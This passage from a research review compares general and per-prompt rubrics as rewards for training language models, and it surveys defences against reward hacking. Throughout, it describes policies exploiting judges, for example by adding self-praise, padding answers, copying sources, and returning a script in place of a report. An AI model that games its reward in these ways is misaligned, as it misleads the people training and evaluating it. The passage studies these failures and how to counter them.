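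Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for every score. The intervals for the two rubric runs do not overlap on IFEval, where per-prompt rubrics score higher, or on HealthBench, where the general rubric scores higher. They overlap on WritingBench and on the overall average. The intervals reflect only the choice of test questions, so repeating the training could move the scores beyond them.

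The HealthBench result is the more surprising of the two, because per-prompt rubrics came last of the four rewards on a benchmark that itself uses per-prompt rubrics. The paper presents its 6.4-point gain in healthcare over continued pretraining on the source documents as one of its largest, but the general rubric gained 10.9 points over the same baseline.

Li and colleagues attribute the IFEval result to the variety of the benchmark's instructions. One prompt sets a word limit and another bans commas, so a fixed list of criteria can't include each prompt's constraint. That would explain why per-prompt criteria are better for grading IFEval answers, but the policy trained on questions about the content of web pages, not on IFEval. The rubric writer was also instructed to avoid checks on exact wording unless the task was about wording or format, so few of the training rubrics can have contained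 constraints like IFEval's. Perhaps training on specific requirements teaches a policy to attend more closely to any request. Or the looser rewards may have taught habits that break constraints, such as giving long and thorough answers. The run that rewarded similarity to a reference answer fell to 10.5, which suggests that a reward can greatly lower the score by teaching such habits.

### Research reports

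In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and then write a long report with citations. Their final system revises its rubrics during training, but they also compared three kinds of fixed rubric. Each run started from the same partly trained model and lasted 500 steps on scientific questions.

A model wrote the closed-book rubrics from the question alone. The model that wrote the search-based rubrics also read the results of a search on the question. The table includes ScholarQA, a test of literature reviews that also grades citations.

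| Training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Per-prompt, closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Per-prompt, search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The model trained with the general rubric scored below the starting model on three of the four tests. Shao and colleagues write that it did worse than the starting model, although its average was 0.1 points higher. The model trained with the closed-book rubrics scored below the starting model on the same three tests.

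All the runs improved on ScholarQA, but the rubrics may not account for most of the gain, because training also included a separate reward for accurate citations throughout these short runs. On the other three tests, no fixed rubric improved on the starting model, which averaged 48.5. The search-based run averaged 48.0, the closed-book run 46.3 and the general run 46.2, so without search results a per-prompt rubric did about as well as a general one.

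The general rubric also scored responses more coarsely than the per-prompt rubrics did, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using specific criteria. The general rubric had a single criterion covering comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence, for which the judge gave one score from 0 to 2. The per-prompt rubrics had several criteria, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. If the judge used only whole numbers for the general score, the eight responses to each question shared three possible values and must often have tied. The citation reward would then have determined much of the update.

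Five hundred steps is also short compared with the 4,000 used to train the final system. Shao and colleagues found that some scores that had looked flat, such as those on DeepResearchBench, rose later.

### Peer reviews

The general rubric did worst in *ActReview*, from September 2026. The policy receives a paper and a type of weakness to look for, such as missing theoretical justification. It then states the problem and, as a second task, suggests a revision. All the runs in the table started from the same fine-tuned model, and GPT-5.4 gave the scores.

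| Reward | Diagnosis: accuracy | Diagnosis: overall | Suggestion: actionability | Suggestion: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| General rubric for the task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Per-prompt rubrics | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the general rubric lowered three of the four scores, and all four were 4 to 8 points lower than after training with a judge that had no rubric. In the ARES experiment, however, the general rubric beat the judge without one by 2.3 points on average. A fine-tuned model may already meet most generic criteria for a review, which would leave GRPO little to learn from, while a judge with no rubric can still score one passable review above another.

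Per-prompt rubrics won by a wide margin, but GPT-5.4 had a lot of information when it wrote them. For each rubric, it was given a human reference, a reference of its own and a range of the fine-tuned model's outputs, so the rubric could reflect both what a good review of that paper says and how the policy tends to fail. GPT-5.4 also supplied the semantic verdicts during training and the final scores. A policy that learned to meet GPT-5.4's standard for a good review would therefore do well on this test even if human reviewers disagreed with that standard. People compared the finished system with other systems, and their preferences largely matched GPT-5.4's, but they did not grade the run trained with the general rubric.

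### HealthBench across three experiments

HealthBench appears in three of the four papers, so it can show where per-prompt rubrics help. The models and judges differ across papers, so only the differences within each row are comparable.

| Experiment | Training prompts | General | Per-prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, second test | HealthBench | 29.0 | 37.2 | +8.2 |
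| Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o rubrics, summed | Medical | 24.7 | 29.8 | +5.1 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, o3-mini rubrics, summed | Medical | 24.7 | 25.6 | +0.9 |
| Shao and colleagues, search-based | Scientific | 36.0 | 37.9 | +1.9 |
| Shao and colleagues, closed-book | Scientific | 36.0 | 34.8 | −1.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Ten domains, 14% medical | 46.0 | 41.5 | −4.5 |

The advantage of per-prompt rubrics is largest when the policy trains on HealthBench's own prompts, and it tends to shrink or reverse when the training prompts are less related to medicine. This may be because per-prompt rubrics teach a policy what answers in a particular field should contain, which helps little in other fields, whereas general criteria such as "accurate" and "complete" mean roughly the same thing in every field. Three papers are too few to establish this, and the IFEval result is evidence against it,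 because per-prompt rubrics did best there on a kind of task that was rare in training.

### Specific criteria or extra information

A per-prompt rubric can help by identifying which aspects of a particular response matter and by supplying facts the judge lacks. For the sodium bicarbonate question, a rubric writer who sees only the question could require "a safe dose for the first four hours", which is specific to the prompt but leaves the judge to decide what dose is safe. A writer who has seen the reference answer can require about 150 mEq.

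Shao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between rubric criteria. They call a criterion assertive if it contains a claim that could be true or false, and referential if it only names a topic to explain or mention. Rubrics can differ from prompt to prompt even if all their criteria are referential.

Two of the experiments include a per-prompt run whose rubric writer saw only the prompt, so the two effects can be roughly separated there.

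| Experiment | General rubric | Per-prompt, from the prompt alone | Per-prompt, with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench | 29.0 | 32.4 | 35.9 |
| Shao and colleagues, average of four tests | 54.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 |

In the first experiment, making the criteria specific added 3.4 points, and showing the rubric writer a reference answer added another 3.5. In the second, the same changes added 0.8 and 1.1 points. The reference answer therefore helped at least as much as specificity in both experiments.

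Neither split is precise. The 29.0 comes from a different set of runs than the other two figures in its row. In that set, the rubrics written from reference answers scored 37.2 instead of 35.9, which would make the share due to information larger. Gunjal and colleagues also tried six rubric writers without reference answers, and the resulting scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, all higher than the general rubric's. Specificity therefore seems to help on HealthBench's own prompts. In the research-report experiment, it helped mainly on ScholarQA. On the other three tests, specificity added 0.2 points and the search results added 1.7.

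The ARES experiment has no run with rubrics written from the question alone, but it does show that giving the rubric writer more information is not enough to make per-prompt rubrics the better reward. The rubric writer worked from the source document, while the judge in the general run had neither the document nor the reference answer, yet the general run scored higher on HealthBench. The run in which the judge saw the reference answer scored higher still, with 50.1 against 41.5 for the per-prompt rubrics. At least for health questions, turning the answer into a list of weighted criteria may have lost information that a direct comparison kept.

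The missing run would give the judge both a general rubric and the reference answer. If it matched the results from per-prompt rubrics, the facts in those rubrics would explain their advantage, and writing separate criteria for each prompt would be unnecessary wherever a good answer exists. Goel and colleagues may have come closest, because their judge could consult a reference solution. If it had that solution in both ablation runs, we would expect the near tie between general guidelines and specific rubrics, since both judges knew the same facts. Gunjal and colleagues or Li and colleagues could do the missing run without new data, because their training sets already include reference answers.

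These experiments also compare per-prompt rubrics with weak general rubrics. The general rubrics in the medical and research-report runs each have four equally weighted criteria and a single combined score, and they served as baselines in papers that proposed other methods. Nobody has run a matched comparison between per-prompt rubrics and a general rubric like Xie and colleagues', which is derived from preference data and has specific checks under each heading.

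### Which kind resists hacking

A policy can exploit its reward and still do well on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues showed this with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise. Training with this judge on instruction-following prompts lowered the policy's score on IFBench, which tests whether responses obey precise instructions, from 31.7 to 23.7. Its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5, compared with 8.5 after training without the bonus. They suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favors some of the same habits.

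A better measure is the gap between the training judge's scores and a held-out judge's scores, and how that gap changes during training. *Rubric Dropout* describes a procedure that would suit this comparison. Every 20 steps, the policy answers questions from a separate benchmark, and both judges grade the answers on that benchmark's rubrics. Policies trained on general and per-prompt rubrics would therefore be tested in the same way. The direction of each judge's scores is the important sign, because a training judge that is merely generous can't make the held-out judge's scores fall.

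None of the five matched comparisons reports this gap. Gunjal and colleagues list the lack of a controlled analysis of reward hacking among their limitations. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* do measure the gap, but they trained only on per-prompt rubrics. No work discussed so far measures it under both kinds of rubric, though such a study may exist. Without one, any claim that one kind resists hacking better is an inference from other evidence.

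In ARES, the run with per-prompt rubrics matched or beat the run with a general rubric on all five tests that a program or an answer key can score. The general-rubric run and the run with no rubric both beat the per-prompt run on HealthBench and WritingBench, which depend on a judge model, possibly because rewards that leave more to the judge train a policy to write what judge models score highly. But most of the differences on the five tests are small, and HealthBench's judge checks physicians' criteria instead of giving a general impression, so the general rubric may have produced better medical answers.

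### Judge bias under any rubric

Wang and colleagues used the self-praise bonus and others like it to study how a policy finds a judge's bias. Their environment, CHERRL, records the judge's ordinary rubric score (the clean score) separately from the bonus, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to gain from the bias instead of from better answers. They define the start of hacking as the first step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature that earns it both pass their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

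They then looked for something in the first 60 steps, before any hacking, that would predict the starting point. They used an odds ratio, which compares how common the favored feature is in successful and unsuccessful responses:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of successful responses (those with a clean score above 0.5) that have the feature, and $q$ is the share of unsuccessful responses that have it. If 20% of successful responses and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.53, so self-praise is associated with failure.

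| Training data | Favored feature | Odds ratio | Step where hacking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, hacking tends to start earlier when the ratio is higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good responses spreads as those responses become more frequent, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. The order stayed the same when they changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0. They suspect that the favored feature was too rare for the policy to find in the two runs without hacking.

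Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Only the set format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B could produce it on request only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. A bias toward a feature that is difficult to produce is therefore slower to exploit.

Changing the criteria would not remove such a bonus, but it could affect how soon a policy finds a bias, because the rubric helps determine which responses count as successful. A general criterion such as "well-organized" gives higher scores to responses with headings, which would lead the policy to find a judge's bias toward headings early. A per-prompt list of facts tends to give higher scores to long responses, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, which would do the same for a bias toward length. Each kind of rubric would then speed up the discovery of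 different biases, but this is untested because Wang and colleagues did not vary the kind of rubric.

They also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without access to the clean score. In five of the six runs with hacking, it placed the start within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, the run with the set format, it was 82 steps late. Such an agent could make the two kinds of rubric easier to compare, although each of these runs had one artificial bias and real judges have many at once.

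### The claim that general rubrics are easier to hack

*Rubric Dropout* argues most clearly that shared criteria are the weak point, because a model can satisfy them on every prompt with one trick. It says that specific, verifiable criteria would be ideal but are hard to maintain across a whole dataset. By this reasoning, a general rubric should be the worst case, because all of its criteria are shared.

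The paper's experiments show severe reward hacking on RubricHub's per-prompt rubrics. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gap between the two judges on difficult HealthBench questions grew from 29 to 44 points. Late in training, that policy earned 98% of the available reward on its training rubrics. Smaller policies had larger gaps, averaging 40.3 points with 8 billion parameters, 46.9 with 4 billion and 50.0 with 1.7 billion. The rubrics contained both shared and prompt-specific criteria, so the runs can't show how a rubric with only shared criteria would compare.

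Models can exploit both general and prompt-specific criteria. Shao and colleagues mention that copying retrieved passages word for word was a way to score well under a citation rule that applied to every prompt. They also trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that lets language models look things up. The initial rubric had one criterion, specific to that request, which was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. This left out almost everything that makes a survey good, and one of the resulting responses was a Python script that claimed to create the survey.

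RubricHub's rubrics could provide a direct test. One policy would train only on the items that recur across prompts, another only on the remaining items, and both judges would grade the two policies on a separate benchmark. If the argument in *Rubric Dropout* is right, the gap between the judges' scores should grow faster for the first policy.

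## Whether per-prompt rubrics can be repaired

Most of the rubrics that policies have exploited so far were lists, mainly of things a response should include, that a model wrote once before training. Defenders of per-prompt rubrics attribute the exploitation to flaws in those lists, not to the practice of writing criteria for each prompt. Researchers have tried finding a rubric's weaknesses before training, adding or rewording criteria during training, and changing how the criteria are turned into a reward. Most of these repairs raise scores, and several do so partly by bringing back a rule that applies to every prompt.

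### Attacking a rubric before training

One way to test a rubric is to try to cheat it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this by having a language model, the attacker, write an answer meant to meet every criterion and still fail the task. For instance, if a rubric asks for a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition contains, the attacker can supply a wrong one.

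The attack counts only if the judge gives the answer full marks and another model, which sees neither the criteria nor the score, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision if the attacking answer now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are still intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

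Across nine sets of response pairs, repairing rubrics written from the prompt alone raised their accuracy at picking the better response from 70.1% to 77.1%. The average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain comes from better criteria rather than longer lists. The most important part of the repair is having the attacker write an answer that meets the rubric but contains a deliberate fault. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault.

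Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts. The table shows their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and average scores on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench.

| Policy | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, unrepaired rubrics | AlpacaEval, repaired rubrics | HealthBench-Hard, unrepaired | HealthBench-Hard, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
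| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

On AlpacaEval, the benefit of repair shrinks from about 6 points for the weakest policy to less than 1 for the strongest. On HealthBench-Hard, it stays near 2 points for all three policies, even though none was trained on medical rubrics.

Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. The results compare finished policies, so they don't show whether the training judge's scores and a held-out judge's scores diverge during training. The attacks also cover only some of the ways a policy could exploit a rubric. An attacking answer must earn full marks, so the search misses answers that fail the most important criterion but make up the points on others. It must also fail the task seriously, so a correct answer that is three times too long would probably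 not count. The same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so its factual errors can become new criteria in the rubric.

### Telling excellent answers apart

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a theorem about which errors in a reward do the most damage. Suppose that training maximizes the reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy is then

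$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ lets the policy chase the reward harder. Let the true quality of the original model's responses be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let their rewards have the same even spread, though possibly in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response that earns reward $u$, the trained policy's response beats one from the original model with probability

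$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,p(u)\,du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The weight $p(u)$ reflects how often the trained policy writes responses with reward $u$. It grows exponentially with $u$, so high rewards have far more influence than low ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a correct reward leads to a win rate of 0.90. The win rate is still 0.90 if the reward reverses the order of the worse half of responses, but it falls to 0.60 if the reward reverses the order of the better half.

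The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on true quality. Two equally good responses must then earn the same reward, so the theorem doesn't describe a policy that gains reward by padding responses with length or stock phrases. It also assumes an even spread, which excludes the ties that rubric rewards produce. The theorem is still a good reason to care about how a rubric ranks the responses it scores highest.

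To improve that ranking, Zhang and colleagues collect responses from models stronger than the policy. They score the responses with the current rubric, take the top two, and ask GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them. The difference becomes a new or sharper criterion, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the rubric required the answer to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis.

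The table compares policies trained from Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics refined in different ways. It gives each policy's win rate against the finished Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, its HealthBench score, and how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement, strong model's pairs | Agreement, weak model's pairs |
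|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from an excellent model | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from an excellent model | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from several excellent models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better comparison responses led to better policies. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. This was deliberate, to keep differences between the writer's and judge's preferences from affecting the comparison. The 5-point gain on HealthBench is more independent evidence than the win rates. Agreement on strong pairs is still below 50%, but ties count as errors, so these rubrics aren't necessarily worse than guessing.

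In longer runs, policies trained with the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later. They may still have declined partly because of the kind of criteria that refinement adds. The most common change, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification, while only 6.6% of changes added a penalty or prohibition. Refinement can therefore add to the reward that a rubric already gives for mentioning things.

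The theorem gives weight to every response that the rubric scores highly, including bad ones. Comparing excellent answers is unlikely to reveal these bad responses, whereas RubricArmor searches for them directly. On the nine sets of response pairs, the refinement method scored 74.0%, 3 points below RubricArmor.

### Adding criteria during training

The argument for writing new criteria during training is that the policy may find a trick nobody anticipated. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a method, OnlineRubrics, that does this at every step. For each prompt, it pairs eight of the policy's responses with eight from an earlier version of the model. A second model, o3-mini, lists differences between the paired responses that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight of these to the original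 rubric, computes the reward and updates the policy.

The paper motivates this with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the update that the true standard of quality would produce, $g_R$ the update from the written rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the criteria missing from it. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The update gets closer to the correct one as the missing criteria carry less weight. But the proof assumes that every written criterion belongs to the true standard. A false criterion adds an error that the bound does not include, and o3-mini can generate such a criterion at any step.

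The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and human-written rubrics. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns show results for policies trained on 1,500 everyday prompts, and the GPQA column for those trained on expert science and mathematics problems.

| Rubric | AlpacaEval (raw / adjusted) | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 46.4 / 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With the universal requirement | 44.4 / 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
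| With criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1 / 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0 / 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 / 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Comparing pairs of responses works better than examining single responses. OnlineRubrics also beats the universal requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues put on every checklist, but much of its lead on AlpacaEval disappears after adjusting for length. With that adjustment, the universal requirement scores 30.3 and the two versions of OnlineRubrics score 30.4 and 31.5.

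Some of the new criteria are general. The instructions for o3-mini are to favor criteria that separate helpful responses from ones "gaming the system", and one resulting criterion, against "over-specification and over-enumeration", would suit almost any prompt. The method seems to re-derive general prohibitions separately for each prompt.

A later test was much less favorable. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy on RubricHub's generated medical rubrics. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the policy trained with OnlineRubrics to the original model on only 10.6% of prompts, compared with 3.1% for fixed rubrics. Responses still averaged 8,736 characters, up from 2,432 before training. The new criteria may help more when people have written the rest of the rubric. The judge's instructions, taken from Mahmoud and colleagues, also penalize long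 answers.

Shao and colleagues use a related method in DR Tulu, where search results had already improved the fixed rubrics. A model compares the policy's current reports on a question and writes positive criteria for useful material that some of them include and negative criteria for recurring faults. A buffer holds the active criteria for each question. The method removes criteria on which all the reports score the same, ranks the rest by how much the scores vary, and keeps only the highest-ranked. Updating the rubrics this way raised scores by up to 2 points.

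Negative criteria address the shortage of prohibitions in generated rubrics. A criterion against replying with code could have penalized the Python script that one policy offered in place of a survey. But ranking criteria by variance may undo this benefit. Once the policy stops breaking a prohibition, every report scores the same on it, so the buffer drops it. If the policy starts breaking it again, it goes unpenalized until the model writes the criterion again.

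### Rewording criteria and checking for evidence

*MetaRubric* changes both the rubric and the way the judge applies it. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. This is meant to keep judges from giving credit for content a response never states.

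The reward also has parts that don't depend on the prompt's own criteria. If $\bar{\rho}$ is the weighted score on those criteria, the rubric reward is

$$R = \min(\bar{\rho},\, U)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

where $U$ measures how well evidence supports the response as a whole, and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. A response with 0.9 on its criteria, 0.5 for support and 0.6 for concision gets $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. In the job-offer example, the imaginary rival offer would lower $U$, and meeting more of the specific criteria could not make up for it. These are general criteria, and the formula gives them much more power than another line in a weighted sum would have.

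As an extra check, a small model reads only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. Correct answers add at most 0.3 to the reward. The policy can't raise this part of the reward by persuading the judge, but it can by packing the response with facts.

After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often. It limits these changes to keep optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. A model also proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria, such as "asks for the patient's location" in place of "considers the patient's location". The method accepts a rewording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on 20 held-out cases and a reviewer finds that the requirement's meaning hasn't changed.

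With Qwen3-4B, the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 10.6 under ordinary GRPO to 13.0. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical abstracts, rose from 72.4% to 78.4%. The PubMedQA gain is reassuring because answers are scored against an answer key. But Dr. GRPO, which changes the update rule and not the rubric, reached 13.3 and 76.6%, so changing the optimizer alone gave much of the same benefit. Each result comes from a single run.

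In an ablation, freezing the wording and weights lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. GPT-5.4-mini served as judge, proposer, reviewer and reference panel, so the panel is less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, though it can still catch careless wording.

### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric as written but leaves a new random subset of its criteria out of the reward at each step. The remaining criteria are the same for all sixteen responses to a prompt, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades the whole list in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

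The idea is that a policy can't rely on a trick that pleases one criterion if that criterion is often absent. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average, so that the response's lead before GRPO's rescaling is $u = \sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion has probability $f$ of being hidden, the lead has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

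Suppose one response leads by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion is independently hidden with probability 0.5, both lead by 0.5 on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first response and 0.16 for the second, so the policy gets a steadier signal from broad improvement. The paper presents this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

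The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The held-out judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the training judge is GPT-4o-mini, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain | Share hidden | Best held-out score | Late held-out score | Late gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
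| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout barely changes how good the policy gets in medicine. It slows the later decline in both domains, but most of the decline remains. In science, the held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak, near step 200, would have kept a score of 67.5, 10 points higher than the best late score with dropout. But a trainer needs some sign of when to stop, and the training judge's rising score doesn't provide one.

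In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a late score of 27.7, slightly worse than hiding none. For the smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, hiding half the criteria made no difference to the late medical score but widened the gap from 50.0 to 52.5. Nearly all of these configurations had only one run.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a near-copy of a hidden criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria express one requirement and each is hidden independently with a 50% chance, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides or keeps each group as a whole. It raised the held-out score late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both domains and three policy sizes.

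The paper also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ most. Its late medical score was 27.0, the lowest of any run, and its training judge gave the most undeserved credit. The criteria on which responses differ most may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu's ranking by variance may have the same problem, although that method also writes new criteria and the test used a simplified version of POW3R.

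Dropout can't reward or penalize anything the full rubric omits. If nearly all of a rubric's weight is for including things, a random half of its criteria will usually have the same imbalance.

### Scoring precision as well as coverage

The ordinary reward measures coverage, the share of the rubric that a response satisfies. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of the response that is both necessary and correct. Their method, FORK, splits a response into $n$ units of about a sentence each. The judge decides whether each unit is factually correct ($C_i = 1$) and whether it is necessary ($N_i = 1$), which gives

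$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\,C_i, \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $R$ is coverage, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the drift penalty above) sets its importance relative to precision. The reward is a harmonic mean, so high coverage can't make up for very low precision, or the reverse.

To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge matches each satisfied criterion to the sentences that address it. Those sentences split one credit equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third of a credit each. Repetition lowers precision because it leaves each sentence with less credit, and the judge sets a minimum that a sentence needs to count as necessary.

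Suppose email A has four sentences. Three are necessary and correct, and the fourth is the imaginary rival offer. Its precision is 0.75 and its coverage is 1, so with $\beta = 1$ its reward is 0.86. Email B has two sentences, both necessary and correct, and its coverage is 0.794, so its reward is 0.89. FORK therefore gives the honest email a higher reward. But if A has five good sentences and one false one, its reward is 0.91, which is again higher than B's. A single falsehood lowers the reward less in a longer response, however serious it is.

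The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts. GPT-5.4 measured coverage and precision, then compared each policy's responses with the original model's, without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to original | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
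| Weighted sum, heavier prohibitions | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Weighted sum, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage and precision, judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Coverage and precision, with shared credits (FORK) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |
| Overall preference over the original model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |

The two general criteria in the fourth row require a response to be necessary and factually correct. The precision term in the next row measures the same two qualities, but the win rate there is 44.0%, compared with 4.3% in the fourth row. The general criteria have little influence as items on a list of about thirty, and the judge gives one verdict on the entire response. The precision term applies them to every sentence and limits the whole reward. A general criterion worth at least a sixth of the reward also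 had a substantial effect in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A general rule's influence on the reward seems to matter more than its presence in the rubric.

FORK uses the same precision rule for every prompt, though the judge needs the prompt's rubric to apply it. Training with FORK also improved compliance with the prohibitions already in the rubrics. The original model met 40.4% of absence-based criteria, the policy trained with a weighted sum met 37.2%, and the policy trained with a version of FORK with $\beta = 1.25$ met 42.9%. That FORK policy met 34.9% of presence-based criteria, almost as many as the weighted-sum policy's 35.3%.

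The last row of the table shows a simpler alternative to FORK. The judge compared each response with one from the original model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together, and the policy received a reward of 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. GPT-5.4 chose the resulting policy over the original model nearly as often as it chose FORK's policy over the original, but FORK's policy scored 5.0 points higher on coverage and 5.7 points higher on precision.

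FORK still has weaknesses. It prevented most of the damage to factual correctness but did not make answers more accurate than before training. GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of FORK's answers at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the original model and 3.77 after training with a weighted sum. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, FORK's coverage was 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for the weighted sum. The training judge is also much weaker on necessity than on correctness. Its verdicts correlated with those of three stronger models at 0.53 on necessity and 0.70 on correctness.

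A more basic problem is that FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if it is necessary for meeting the rubric, so it can penalize good advice that the rubric omits. The generated rubric for the woman in labor left out the advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes first. A weighted sum gives a response no credit for including this advice, while FORK's precision measure, which discourages padding, counts it as unnecessary and lowers the reward.

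### The cost of moving criteria

Ryu and colleagues also compared three ways to define precision. The first applied the general tests of necessity and correctness directly, the second used criteria that a model wrote for each prompt before training, and the third rewrote those criteria at every step. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 preferred each policy to the original model, under the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues and under those from the OnlineRubrics paper.

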